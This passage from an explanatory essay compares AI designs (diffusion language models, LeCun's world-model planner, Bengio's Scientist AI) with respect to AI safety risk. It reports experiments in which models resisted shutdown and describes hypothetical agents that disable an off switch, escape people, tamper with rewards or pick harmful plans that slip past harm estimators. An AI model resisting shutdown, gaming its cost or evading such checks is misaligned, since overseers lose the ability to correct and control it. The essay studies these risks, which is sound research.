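The ambiguity about where peer-preservation comes from also applies to a more direct test of self-preservation. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reports that Schlatter and colleagues (2026) asked thirteen leading models to solve a list of math problems and run a command to get each new one. A model counted as resisting shutdown if it kept answering problems when it should have been switched off. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

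There are at least three ways to explain this:

- The models may have absorbed a wish to survive from human writing.
- Reward for completed tasks may have taught them to work around anything that stops them, including a shutdown.
- They may have misjudged which instruction took priority, in which case clearer wording should help.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* is sceptical, pointing out that the models did no significant harm and that most of the results for the less capable ones could count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also doubts that the experiment is strong evidence about situations where both the request to shut down and the reasons for it are clear. Schlatter and colleagues conclude only that resistance may arise in some leading systems and some situations, and may be hard to eliminate.

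Bengio and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that models resist shutdown "when faced with incomplete objectives". That wording fits an explanation based on rewards for finishing tasks better than one based on a general drive to survive. A researcher could test the two explanations by sending the shutdown notice after the last problem. Resistance should mostly disappear if it came from task rewards, but remain if it came from a drive for self-preservation. The researcher could also tell the model that another program will solve the remaining problems. This should remove most resistance aimed only at getting the problems solved, unless the model rates the other program as unreliable.

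## A diffusion language model trained with rewards

DeepSeek added rewards to a language model that still wrote from left to right. With a diffusion language model, researchers can instead drop the left-to-right order and keep the tokens, the transformer, the human training text and the rewards. If LeCun and Bengio were objecting to the same thing, dropping that order should weaken both of their objections.

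### Learning to fill gaps

Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained a transformer called LLaDA to fill gaps in text. For each training text, the software picks a masking rate $t$ at random between 0 and 1 and hides each token with that probability. At a rate of one half, "The keys are in the drawer" might become "The □ are □ the □". The network sees the words on both sides of a gap and gives every possible token a probability of belonging there. The loss is

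$$L=-\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\ \text{hidden}}\log q(x_i\mid \tilde{x})\right],$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the text with its gaps. Dividing by $t$ compensates for the smaller number of gaps at low masking rates. On average, this loss is at least as large as minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the whole text, which is the quantity that ordinary pretraining reduces. Training therefore still pushes the model to make human-written text probable.

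To generate an answer, the software starts with only gaps. Suppose the model must translate "Les clés sont dans le tiroir" into six English tokens in three steps. The network first predicts all six at once. The software keeps the two predictions with the highest probability, perhaps "The" and "drawer", and hides the other four again. In the second step, it keeps "in" and "the". In the third, it fills the last two gaps at the same time and gets the ungrammatical "The key are in the drawer".

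The network made this mistake because it filled two gaps in the same step, so its choice of "key" did not depend on its choice of "are". *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) gives "she sell" as a typical error of this kind.

### Errors that the model can undo

LLaDA's standard method can't repair "key", because it never changes a prediction once it has kept it. If each token has a 5% chance of being wrong, all six are right with probability $0.95^6$, or 74%, the same as for a model that writes from left to right. LeCun's formula $(1-e)^n$ depends on each token being final, not on the order of writing. So plain masked diffusion still has the flaw that LeCun blamed on the autoregressive factorisation, even though it doesn't use that factorisation.

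Now let the software hide each filled position again, one at a time, and have the network refill it. With "are" already in place, "keys" becomes the obvious choice. Suppose that refilling corrects a wrong token with probability $c=0.8$ and spoils a right one with probability $s=0.005$. If a share $w_k$ of tokens is wrong after $k$ rounds of revision, then

$$w_{k+1}=(1-c)\,w_k+s\,(1-w_k),\qquad P(\text{all six right})=(1-w_k)^6,$$

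provided that errors at different positions are independent. The share of wrong tokens falls from 5% to 1.5% after one round and 0.8% after two, so the chance of a perfect translation rises from 74% to 91% and then 95%. It levels off at about 96%, where corrections and new errors balance.

This is the same two-state chain of errors and recovery, with one chain for each position. When a model writes from left to right, a wrong token stays in the text even if a later sentence corrects it. With a diffusion model, only the last draft counts, however often a position was wrong in earlier drafts.

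Longer answers are still less likely to be perfect. At the floor of 0.6% wrong tokens, a 1,000-token answer is perfect only 0.2% of the time. The $e$ in the formula is now the error rate left after revision. More revision can lower it, but only to that floor, because the network sometimes replaces correct tokens with wrong ones. If it never did, five rounds of revision would make 98% of the 1,000-token answers perfect.

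The assumption of independence is doubtful. If the model had written "The key is in the drawer", the two wrong words would support each other, and refilling them one at a time might change neither. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *LLaDA2.1*, a report on a much larger model, say that compounding errors are particularly severe in diffusion models because they fill many positions at once. They think autoregressive models are less affected and can correct themselves through long written reasoning. Kuleshov and colleagues call the mistakes of autoregressive models permanent. An autoregressive model can't change a token it has already written, but it can often still correct its answer, as R1's corrections of its own working show.

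### What the larger models do

Engineers have found several ways to let the network revise tokens it has already filled in. The software can hide some of them again, as in the example. Developers can also corrupt the training text with random words instead of gaps, so that the network learns to treat any token it sees as possibly wrong. A third method, used in LLaDA2.1, overwrites a token whenever the network gives a different one a high enough probability.

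Letting the model revise its text by remasking tokens improves quality but takes more computation. In one comparison that Kuleshov and colleagues report, plain masked diffusion scored 0.04 on a measure of text quality. With remasking, the score rose to 0.40 at 1,024 steps and 0.66 at 4,096, compared with 0.76 for an autoregressive model.

Most large diffusion models have also partly returned to generating text from left to right. They finish one block of tokens before starting the next, which lets them generate answers of any length and reuse earlier computation.

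| Model | Parameters | Starting point | Block length | Can it change a filled token? | Trained by RL? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 8 billion | Trained from scratch | Whole answer, or optional blocks | No | No |
| LLaDA2.0 | 100 billion | An autoregressive model | 32 tokens | No | No, only on pairs of better and worse answers |
| LLaDA2.1 | 100 billion | LLaDA2.0 | 32 tokens | Yes, even in earlier blocks | Yes |
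| DiffusionGemma | 25 billion | Google's autoregressive Gemma 4 | 256 tokens | Yes, until the block is finished | Yes |

DiffusionGemma needs 40 blocks for a 10,000-token answer. If 1% of finished blocks contained an error that ruined the answer, the same formula, applied to blocks instead of tokens, gives a 67% chance of an answer without such an error. LLaDA2.1 can avoid some of these ruined answers by reopening earlier blocks. With that feature on, the 100-billion-parameter version's average score on ten benchmarks rose from 70.7 to 72.7.

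The first LLaDA did well for its size. It scored 65.9% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 70.7% on school mathematics problems, while Meta's autoregressive LLaMA3 8B scored 65.4% and 53.1%. LLaDA was several points behind on tests of everyday common sense. Nie and colleagues suspect that differences in training data explain much of this mixed pattern. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Min and colleagues, 2026) presents a later 8-billion-parameter model, which was trained on 12 trillion tokens instead of 2.3 trillion and scored 21.6 points higher than the first on a set of hard reasoning tasks.

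*LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of the factorisation. The researchers treated an autoregressive model, Ling-flash-2.0, as a diffusion model with blocks of one token. They trained it on larger and larger blocks, up to 4,096 tokens, and then shrank the blocks to 32. The resulting model averaged 73.2 across their benchmarks, compared with 72.2 for Ling-flash-2.0. The two models also differ in their later training, so the one-point gap is weak evidence about diffusion. But if writing from left to right were the main thing holding language models back, one would expect removing it to help more.

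Inception's Mercury 2.5 may be the strongest diffusion language model of 2026. Ermon, in *Introducing Mercury 2.5*, calls it the most capable on the market and, to the company's knowledge, the largest ever trained. He compares its quality to that of cheaper models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 but gives no test scores. DiffusionGemma scores lower than an autoregressive Gemma 4 of the same size on every quality test in Google's own comparison but writes about three and a half times as fast, according to The Decoder's *Google's new open model DiffusionGemma generates text from noise*. Speed is the main reason to use diffusion language models so far. Nobody has yet trained one with as much data and computing power as the leading autoregressive models.

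### What remains of LeCun's case

The argument from compounding errors does not hold for revisable diffusion models, at least within a block. These models also come somewhat closer to the search that LeCun asks for, because they improve a whole draft over many steps. But the network revises the draft towards likely text, and nothing separately checks whether the draft solves the problem.

Being able to write in any order helps with some tasks. Nie and colleagues gave models a line from a famous Chinese poem and asked for the line before or after it. GPT-4o got the next line right 83% of the time but the previous line only 34% of the time, while LLaDA got 49% and 42%.

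But it doesn't make a model a good planner. Before any reward training, LLaDA solved at most 12% of small 4×4 Sudokus, even though Sudoku ought to suit a system that can fill in the easiest squares first. Google's *DiffusionGemma* developer guide says that the model solves almost no Sudokus until it is fine-tuned on them.

LeCun's objection to predicting tokens applies in full to diffusion language models. Some researchers now run diffusion on lists of numbers that stand for tokens, which would let a program adjust a draft smoothly, as LeCun wants. But the model would still have to reproduce every word, whereas a JEPA is meant to leave out detail that it can't predict.

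His objection about actions still applies too. Suppose an agent built on DiffusionGemma has to free up disk space, and drafts a delete command together with a forecast of what the command will do. The network can use the forecast to revise the command that comes before it, which a left-to-right model could do only by writing the forecast first. That is an advantage, but nothing in the usual training makes the model write a forecast. And if the command deletes backups, revising the draft after the software has run it won't restore them.

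### Rewarding a diffusion model

Reinforcement learning requires the probability of the model's answer so that training can raise or lower it. For an autoregressive model, the chain rule gives this probability. A diffusion model can fill in the same six tokens in 720 orders, even if it fills only one gap per step, and an exact calculation would have to include all of them.

*d1* (Zhao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses a shortcut to estimate the probability of an answer. It hides the entire answer, runs the network once to get each token's probability, and multiplies these probabilities. This ignores how the tokens depend on one another. If a model writes "she sells" half the time and "they sell" the other half, the shortcut gives each phrase a probability of 1/4, and gives the ungrammatical "she sell" 1/4 too. *d1* also hides random parts of the question, different ones at each update, so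 it can reuse the same answers for more updates.

The rest of the method closely follows DeepSeek's, with rewards for correct results and the right format. Zhao and colleagues applied this to LLaDA directly, and also after fine-tuning it on 1,000 worked solutions, many of which include checking and backtracking. With answers of up to 256 tokens, accuracy changed as follows:

| Task | LLaDA | With RL | With fine-tuning, then RL |
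|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems | 76.7% | 79.8% | 81.1% |
| Competition mathematics | 32.4% | 37.2% | 38.6% |
| Reaching a target number by arithmetic | 19.5% | 31.3% | 32.0% |
| 4×4 Sudoku | 6.7% | 12.9% | 16.7% |

The gains are probably slightly overstated, because Zhao and colleagues trained a separate model for each task, tested the RL-trained models every 100 steps and reported the best result. Still, accuracy rose on all four tasks, so learning from reward doesn't depend on generating text from left to right.

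Larger projects have since adopted the idea. Bie and colleagues used RL on the 100-billion-parameter LLaDA2.1 with a better estimate of each answer's probability, though they don't report how much of the model's performance came from RL. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Thakoor, 2026) describes a training stage that combines RL with training to make the model faster.

### Both routes to agency stay open

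A masked diffusion model could still acquire agency through imitation or reward. LLaDA was trained on text from the web, and to fill a gap in a tenant's letter it still has to infer what the tenant wants. LLaDA2.0 and DiffusionGemma began as autoregressive models, so they may also retain what those models learned about human aims.

Given the thriller about the scheduling assistant, an ideal diffusion model and an ideal left-to-right model would write a resistant reply equally often, because both learn how often people write each kind of text.

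In theory, reward also works the same way in both kinds of model, because the formula for the best model under a KL penalty applies to complete answers, regardless of the order in which their tokens were generated. Real training uses rough estimates of the answers' probabilities, so the result could differ from the formula's, but that is no reason to expect less resistance.

The rewards in d1 are about as harmless as R1-Zero's, since nothing the model writes can change the solution to a Sudoku. But over-optimising a score can go wrong in diffusion models. Kuleshov and colleagues describe designing a molecule by steering each step towards strong binding with its target. Steering too hard may produce a molecule that chemists can't make.

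None of the papers on diffusion models discussed here tests for self-preservation or reward hacking. The argument that Bengio's objection still applies to these models therefore rests on how they work, not on observed behavior.

DiffusionGemma would be a good model to test, because Thakoor reports that it can still write from left to right with only a small loss of quality. Researchers could give it the same shutdown notices thousands of times in each mode and compare how often it resists. The parameters would be identical, so any difference would have to come from the way it writes. However, a higher rate in one mode might only mean that the model misreads instructions more often there. Running the same prompts on a copy saved before the RL stage would help show whether reward had made resistance more common.

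## LeCun's world-model planner

Unlike diffusion language models, the planner LeCun wants to build uses neither tokens nor human text. It predicts the effects of actions, learns mostly from video, and pursues a goal that its designers write down. Because it has almost everything LeCun finds missing from language models, it is a good system for checking which of Bengio's objections still apply.

### The parts of the design

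LeCun described the planner in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), a position paper that presents a design and no working system. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* divides the design into six modules. In a robot that has to carry a cup of tea along a table, they would do the following:

- The perception module is an encoder that turns camera images into a list of numbers describing the state of the world, such as where the cup is.
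- The world model predicts the next state from the current state and an imagined action.
- The cost module gives each state a number, which is higher for worse states. It has a fixed part, the intrinsic cost, and a trainable part, the critic, which learns to predict how much intrinsic cost will follow later.
- The short-term memory stores past states with their costs, so that the critic can learn from them.
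- The actor searches for a sequence of actions with a low total cost.
- The configurator adjusts the other modules to the task.

In LeCun's paper, the intrinsic cost measures the agent's "discomfort", which he compares to pain and hunger. The cost might be low when a legged robot stands up or when people nearby are happy, and high near a fire. It must stay fixed, unaffected by learning or outside interference, which LeCun says will prevent "uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". Steven Byrnes (2023) collects the paper's passages on the intrinsic cost in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*.

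In its simplest form, the planner looks $H$ steps ahead and picks the actions that minimise the summed cost of the states it predicts:

$$a^*_{0:H-1}=\arg\min_{a_{0:H-1}}\sum_{t=1}^{H}C(\hat s_t),\qquad \hat s_{t+1}=F(\hat s_t,a_t).$$

Here $F$ is the world model, $\hat s_0$ is the encoder's description of the present, and $C$ is the intrinsic cost plus the critic's estimate.

Suppose the cup is three steps from its destination and a laptop lies in the way. The cost of each state is the remaining distance, plus 5 if the cup is above the laptop. On the direct route, the remaining distances after each of four steps are 2, 1, 0 and 0, and the cup crosses the laptop once, for a total cost of 8. On a detour, the distances are 3, 2, 1 and 0, for a total of 6, so the robot takes it. If the designers had set the laptop penalty at 2, the direct route's total would have been 5, and the robot would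 have carried the tea over the laptop.

A real robot has too many possible routes to list, so LeCun wants every module to be differentiable. A program can then calculate which small changes to the actions would lower the total cost. The 2022 design also has a faster mode, in which the actor reacts without planning, using habits learned from earlier plans. LeCun criticizes LLM agents for acting without predicting the results, but his own robot would do the same in this mode.

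### Training an encoder that doesn't collapse

A language model's targets are fixed tokens from existing text. A JEPA predicts the output of its own encoder, so training can make the targets easier to predict instead of improving the predictions. In the extreme case, the encoder collapses, producing the same output for every input.

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, a project at Meta that LeCun worked on, hide patches of a video and train the model to predict the representation of what is missing. The loss is

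$$L=\big\|P(E_\theta(x),m)-\mathrm{sg}(E_{\bar\theta}(y))\big\|_1,$$

where $x$ is the video with patches missing, $y$ is the full video, and $m$ marks where the patches were. $P$ is the predictor and $E$ the encoder. The targets come from a second copy of the encoder, whose parameters $\bar\theta$ are a running average of the first one's. The symbol $\mathrm{sg}$ means that training treats the targets as fixed, so it can't adjust them directly to match the predictions. This discourages collapse in practice, although an encoder with a constant output would still have a loss of zero.

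A newer method, SIGReg, pushes the representations towards a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread in every direction, which rules out a constant output. Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) found in *H-JEPA* that another kind of collapse can still occur. If the training videos came from 1,000 kitchens, the encoder could give each kitchen its own random list of numbers and encode nothing about the robot. The lists would have the right spread, and prediction would be perfect because the kitchen stays the same throughout each video. But a planner couldn't use the lists to locate the robot's arm.

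When Zhang and colleagues trained on robot videos from many different places, the model did collapse in this way and its plans were useless. They fixed it by adding an inverse-dynamics loss, which trains a small network to infer the action taken between two consecutive states. The encoder then has to keep information about the arm. The collapse shows a weakness in the idea of keeping whatever is predictable, since the most predictable part of a video may matter least for the task.

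### V-JEPA 2 on real robots

Assran and colleagues trained their encoder, which has up to a billion parameters, on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze it and trained a 300-million-parameter world model, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of robot arm video and records of the arm's movements. The data included failed attempts, and the researchers used no rewards or task descriptions.

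To plan, the software encodes the current camera image and a photograph of the goal. It draws 800 random candidate movements and uses the world model to predict the result of each. It keeps those whose predicted results are closest to the goal, draws new candidates near them, and repeats this ten times. The arm makes the chosen movement, and the software plans again from the new camera image.

Assran and colleagues tried this in two laboratories absent from the training data, with ten attempts per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a model they trained to imitate people operating the same kind of robot.

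| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the hand to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

The researchers also tested, in one laboratory, Cosmos, which predicts video instead of abstract representations. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC, and never completed a pick-and-place task. These results are good evidence for LeCun's view that a planner shouldn't try to predict every detail.

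The success rates depend on a fair amount of human help. For pick-and-place tasks, people supplied photographs of two intermediate stages as well as the goal, and the researchers tried several camera positions before finding one that worked well.

The world model is also autoregressive, and Assran and colleagues report that errors accumulate when it predicts several steps ahead. LeCun's planner changes what the model predicts and adds a search, but it keeps the autoregression that he blames for compounding errors in language models. It has one advantage over a chatbot in limiting these errors, because each new camera image replaces the predicted state with an observed one.

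### Planning further ahead

AMI Labs has raised $1.03 billion, but its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, says it is starting with fundamental research and won't have a product in three months, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. Its published research is therefore the best guide to what it is building.

*H-JEPA*, an October 2026 paper by LeCun and four co-authors, implements the hierarchy that LeCun had proposed as a way to predict further ahead. All five list AMI as an affiliation. In one test, a simulated four-legged "ant" had to cross a maze. The top level plans towards the goal in large steps. Its first predicted state becomes the subgoal for the level below, and so on down to the lowest level, which moves the legs. The ant reached the goal in 18% of attempts with one level and 73% with three, which also used less computation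 for planning. A version with three timescales but a single shared representation did about half as well, so the abstract representations help too.

The higher levels kept the ant's position in the maze and lost much of the detail about its legs, which move too fast to predict far ahead. More levels don't always help. A fourth level lowered the ant's success rate to 63%, and a three-level planner did badly at pushing a block, probably because the recordings were too short to provide enough training data. Zhang and colleagues compared their plans with recordings of real robots but have not yet used the hierarchy to control one.

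Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) tested whether larger world models plan better in *RoboJEPA*, training models with up to 8 billion parameters on about 15,000 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. Given only a photograph of the final goal, the largest model grasped an object in 67% of attempts, lifted one in 50%, and completed pick-and-place in 27%. V-JEPA 2-AC had a higher pick-and-place rate, but it was also given intermediate photographs.

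Zholus and colleagues also trained their models to predict ten steps ahead, instead of two, from their own predictions. Errors then accumulated less, and larger models did better at steering an arm around an obstacle, which they hadn't done reliably before. The RoboJEPA paper comes from Meta and research institutes in Montreal, and LeCun is not an author, although French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) presents RoboJEPA as AMI's work.

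### An agent with a written goal

LeCun's planner is an agent by Bengio's definition, more clearly so than any language model. It predicts the effects of each action sequence and selects one because of those effects. Its agency comes from the cost function and the search. The world model alone isn't an agent, because it only fits recorded data.

The planner is unlikely to copy human drives. V-JEPA 2's training videos show many people, and people controlled the robots in its action data, but its world model learned to predict what happens after an action, not which action a person would choose. If it learned that people resist being locked up, the planner could use that fact to predict their behavior without resisting confinement itself. Assran and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both suggest connecting planners to language models so that users can state goals in words. This might weaken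 the separation between predicting people and acting like them. If the language model misread a request because of something it had learned from human writing, it could give the planner the wrong goal.

The top-level goal is also explicit, so it isn't the implicit agency that Bengio fears most, but the planner finds its subgoals itself. One of them could be disabling its off switch, as with the agent that earned more points for sorting files if it did so. If a planner's cost falls with every sorted file and its world model is good enough to predict a shutdown, the lowest-cost plan includes disabling the switch, even though nobody trained the planner with rewards or showed it a person resisting. Bengio's argument about instrumental goals therefore still applies without token prediction and human text, and a better world model makes such plans easier to find.

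Developers can at least inspect the planner's subgoals. Zhang and colleagues trained networks that turn predicted states back into pictures, so a person could see where the ant was heading. At the higher levels, the pictures no longer show its legs in detail. Similarly, a picture of a room might not reveal that a robot planned to disable a switch there.

### Guardrail costs

LeCun proposes to deal with dangerous plans by adding guardrail costs, which penalize harmful states whatever the task is. They are part of the design he called "objective-driven AI" in slides for a talk at MIT (LeCun, 2023). AMI's mission statement, which Conffab reposted, also mentions guardrails and lists industrial process control, robotics and healthcare as areas where safety matters.

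A guardrail applies to predicted states, so it can reject a plan before the robot moves. In its planning mode, the planner must predict the results of its actions before acting, which an LLM agent might or might not do before writing a command. This is an advantage if the planner predicts a harmful result and the guardrail detects it.

A large enough gain on the task can outweigh a guardrail that is just another cost term, as in the laptop example. Designers could instead forbid harmful states outright, but they would still need a way to recognise them. Abstraction helps planning but makes harmful states harder to recognise. In H-JEPA, the top level can't penalise a harm that depends on a detail it has discarded, such as where a robot's elbow will be when a child walks past. Lower levels would have to detect the harm, and they predict only a short way ahead.

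The published planners don't test LeCun's answer. V-JEPA 2-AC, H-JEPA and RoboJEPA choose actions by their predicted distance from a goal or subgoal, with no critic and no penalty for harm. Assran and colleagues did limit each movement to about 13 centimetres, but they did so because the world model was trained on few larger movements.

### Byrnes's objection

Byrnes accepts that the architecture could lead to a controllable and kind AI system, but only if somebody works out what to write in the intrinsic cost module to give a highly capable agent good motives. Nobody knows how to solve this hard problem, which the 2022 paper covers in a few sentences.

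He begins with hunger, pain and curiosity, three drives that LeCun suggests. A robot that dislikes a low battery has a reason to secure its own power supply in case people refuse to recharge it. A curious one has a reason to escape people who might not give it enough new things to explore. Leaving out these drives wouldn't solve the problem, because an agent that only wants to design a better solar cell would have the same instrumental goals.

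LeCun also suggests drives that would make the agent sociable, such as a lower cost when people nearby are happy. Byrnes imagines building such a drive by having people rate video frames from 1 to 10 on questions such as "Is a human praising me right now?" Developers would then train a network to predict the ratings, freeze it, and put it in the cost module. An agent could get an excellent score by strapping people to beds and giving them heroin until they thank it. Byrnes isn't certain that an agent would do exactly this, but he sees no strong reason to expect otherwise.

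The frozen network would have to score scenes unlike any that people had rated, and the critic would have to score plans unlike any that the agent had tried. Both will make mistakes in unfamiliar situations. The planner makes this worse because it searches for plans with low costs, and these include harmful plans that the network or the critic wrongly rates as excellent.

Fixing the cost in advance protects against one kind of reward tampering. A planner that judges predicted states with its present cost module gains nothing by overwriting that module. The critic weakens this protection because it learns to predict the module's output, and a tampered module would output a low cost. A fixed cost also keeps its designers' mistakes, and an agent can get a falsely good score without altering the module. In one of Byrnes's examples, an agent edits films of happy people until odd textures in the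 picture produce an absurdly good score.

### When one harmful plan in a hundred passes

Suppose a planner considers 50,000 plans, of which 49,000 are harmless and 1,000 are harmful but score well on the task. A harm estimator never flags a harmless plan, and it catches 99% of the harmful ones and adds 100 to the cost of each, so about 10 harmful plans get through without the added cost.

The planner picks the plan with the lowest total cost. If the 10 harmful plans that pass have a task cost of 2 and the best harmless plan has a task cost of 5, the planner picks a harmful plan every time. Choosing at random among the plans that pass would produce a harmful one only about once in 4,900 tries. In this case the estimator gives no protection, even though it is right about 99% of harmful plans.

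This happens only when a harmful plan does the task better than every harmless one. The best plan for carrying tea is probably harmless. The danger is greater when causing harm helps with the task, as when a factory can produce more by skipping its safety checks.

LeCun's side could reply that engineers will build better estimators. With a miss rate of 0.01%, the chance that any of the 1,000 harmful plans passes is only about 10%. But if the planner considered a hundred times as many plans, about 10 harmful ones would again pass, so the estimator has to improve as the search grows. Counting plans may even understate the problem, because a differentiable planner follows the slope of the total cost downhill, and an error in the harm estimator can create a slope that leads it to a harmful plan.

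Engineers could also penalise uncertainty, for example by training five harm estimators and rejecting a plan if any of them flags it as harmful. If each missed 1% of harmful plans and their mistakes were independent, almost no harmful plans would pass. But estimators trained on similar data tend to miss the same plans. If all five missed the same 0.5% of harmful plans, about 5 of the 1,000 would still pass. An uncertainty penalty would also reject unfamiliar plans that are safe, and it conflicts with LeCun's advice that a system unsure of an action's result should try it and learn. A robot could follow both rules by experimenting only where mistakes would do little harm.

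Another option is to search less. If a planner considered only 100 plans in the same proportions, two would be harmful, and the chance that either passed would be about 2%. The planner in *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) works roughly this way. One model proposes actions like those in its training data, and a world model scores them. This keeps the search near familiar behaviour, but it gives up some of the ability to solve new problems that made LeCun want search. If the recorded actions come from people, it also brings back imitation, which LeCun's planner otherwise mostly avoids.

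## Bengio's Scientist AI predictor

LeCun's planner mostly avoids human drives by learning from video and choosing actions by search. Bengio wants to build a system with no goals of its own while keeping the text, the large neural networks and an objective much like that of pretraining. In July 2026, Bengio and colleagues set out a design in which a predictor reads a statement, such as "it rains in Montreal on 1 January 2030", and gives the probability that it is true. New labels on the training data should keep the predictor from picking up goals by imitating people, and a restriction on training should keep it from picking them up through reward.

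### What happens to "the Earth is flat"

In the first step, contextualization, a program turns every source into records of two kinds. A factual observation records a measurement, the output of a program that someone ran, or a proven statement. A communication act records that a named source said something, with the place and date. For example, the Flat Earth Society's website claims that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s². The record would be that the website made this claim in 2025, which is true even though the claim is false. Text with no truth value, such as "Hello!", can be recorded in the same way, because "Yoshua said 'Hello!'" is either true or false.

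Nearly all ordinary text is treated as communication acts. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that engineers would label whole sources as factual, such as a database of formally checked proofs, instead of judging each sentence. The factual records serve mainly to teach the network what a statement about the world itself looks like. Users can then ask about psychology or politics in that form, even though the training data contain few verified facts about either.

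The predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior,

$$P_n(y\mid x)=P_0(y\mid x,D_n),$$

where $D_n$ is the set of $n$ records and $P_0$ is the prior, which favours causal explanations with short descriptions. Training reduces an objective $J(Q)$ that is zero only if the predictor $Q$ gives the posterior's answer to every question. Bengio and colleagues require $J$ to have this property but do not commit to a formula for it.

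A second model, the explainer, generates unobserved statements that might explain a record. When the record is a claim, one of these statements must be the claim itself, so for the society's claim the predictor has to estimate the probability that the Earth is flat. Another could be that the society's members distrust official sources. Training favours probabilities that make the records likely and are consistent with one another.

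Suppose the records include 1,000 posts claiming that the Earth is flat. A community of believers had a 90% chance of forming if the Earth were flat and a 30% chance if it were round, and its members would post equally often either way. All 1,000 posts together then only triple the odds of a flat Earth, and another 1,000 from the same community would not raise them further. But direct flights between Chile and Australia take about 13 hours, far too short for the distance on the usual flat-Earth map. If records like this are a million times more likely if the Earth is round, starting odds of 1 to 1 become 3 to 1,000,000, a probability of about 0.0003% that the Earth is flat.

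Wiblin pointed out that today's language models don't usually say the Earth is flat either. Bengio agreed that they don't if they recognise the claim as a conspiracy theory and aren't playing the role of a believer. He expects the Scientist AI to have a bigger advantage on biases that most people share, which language models reproduce.

The explainer also helps when someone asks a question. It proposes several sets of statements, the predictor samples whether each statement is true, and the software averages the resulting answers:

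$$Q(y\mid x)\approx\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}Q(y\mid x,z_k),$$

where $z_k$ is the $k$-th set with its sampled truth values. Bengio and colleagues compare such a set to a proof sketch, which can justify more confidence in a conjecture than a first impression would.

### Whether the labels are enough

Contextualization leaves human drives in the data. The network still has to infer what people want in order to predict what they say, but it outputs a probability instead of writing what they would say or do next. This protection depends on how people use the predictor. One can in principle recover next-token probabilities from it, and software that sampled from them would generate text as a base model does, including the words of rogue characters.

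"X is true" may also not keep its meaning in fields with few factual records. A network could learn to interpret it as "experts would say X", which would fit most records about history nearly as well. Bengio and colleagues reply that a single fact can explain claims, denials, translations and measurements, so a network that misinterpreted the phrase would need a more complicated account of the data. They present this as an assumption to test, for instance by asking the same question in both forms and comparing the answers.

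Wiblin suggested that the predictor might answer "I don't know" outside mathematics and science. Bengio would accept that, because he wants probabilities far from 0 and 1 where the evidence is weak. This is a good response when the predictor is uncertain, but it doesn't help if the predictor has learned the wrong meaning and is confident in it.

Another objection is that sorting text into facts and claims requires taking a position on whether moral statements can be true. Bengio and colleagues avoid taking one by recording "torture is wrong" as something a person said. They accept that the predictor may never converge on the moral truth, if there is one.

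### Consequence-invariance

Contextualization deals with imitation, and consequence-invariance is meant to deal with reward. It requires that the training objective, the rule for updating the network and the rule for choosing among saved versions not favour or penalise a predictor because of what releasing its answers does, would do or ought to do. This requirement removes the incentive to cause a bank run, but the predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its answers.

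Bengio and colleagues also state a formal version, which uses symmetries. Let $\sigma$ be a reshuffling of possible worlds that leaves the past alone and preserves every prior probability, such as swapping heads and tails in all future tosses of a fair coin. Let $\sigma Q$ be the predictor that answers each question as $Q$ would answer the reshuffled one, so $(\sigma Q)(y\mid x)=Q(\sigma y\mid\sigma x)$. Training is consequence-invariant if, for every such $\sigma$,

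$$J(\sigma Q)=J(Q)\quad\text{and}\quad \nu(\sigma Q\to\sigma Q')=\nu(Q\to Q'),$$

where $\nu(Q\to Q')$ is the probability that one training step turns $Q$ into $Q'$.

Suppose two predictors are equally accurate, but releasing one leads a town to paint its bridge red and releasing the other leads it to paint the bridge blue. Nothing in the past favours either colour. If the objective gave the first predictor a higher score for leading to a red bridge, swapping the colours would reverse the scores, which the first equation rules out.

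The formal condition is weaker where the world has no such symmetry. In one of the paper's examples, a marker moves left or right along a line, and published forecasts nudge its steps. A predictor that respects the mirror symmetry can't steer the marker towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to pull equally hard towards −5, but it can steer the marker towards zero, which is its own mirror image. It is hard to name an equally probable mirror image of people losing control of an AI system. Bengio and colleagues call this dependence on symmetries a critical caveat and do not analyse it. They also say that the condition is hard to check from a system's behaviour, and that its exact relation to the rule in words still needs work.

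In practice, a company could also follow the rule in every training run and still select for consequences between runs, by keeping the designs whose predictions pleased customers and dropping the others. Developers may, however, add the observed effects of one predictor to the next one's records as ordinary data.

### Withholding dangerous answers

The surrounding software, or scaffold, decides whether to release an answer. Designers describe a harm $H$ in ordinary language, and the same predictor estimates how likely $H$ is if the software releases the answer $q$ and if it stays silent. The guardrail compares the two:

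$$\Delta=\max\big\{0,\ \operatorname{logit}Q(H\mid c,\text{release }q)-\operatorname{logit}Q(H\mid c,\text{withhold})\big\}.$$

Here $c$ is the context and $\operatorname{logit}(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, also called the log-odds. If $\Delta$ is at least some threshold $\alpha$, the software withholds the answer.

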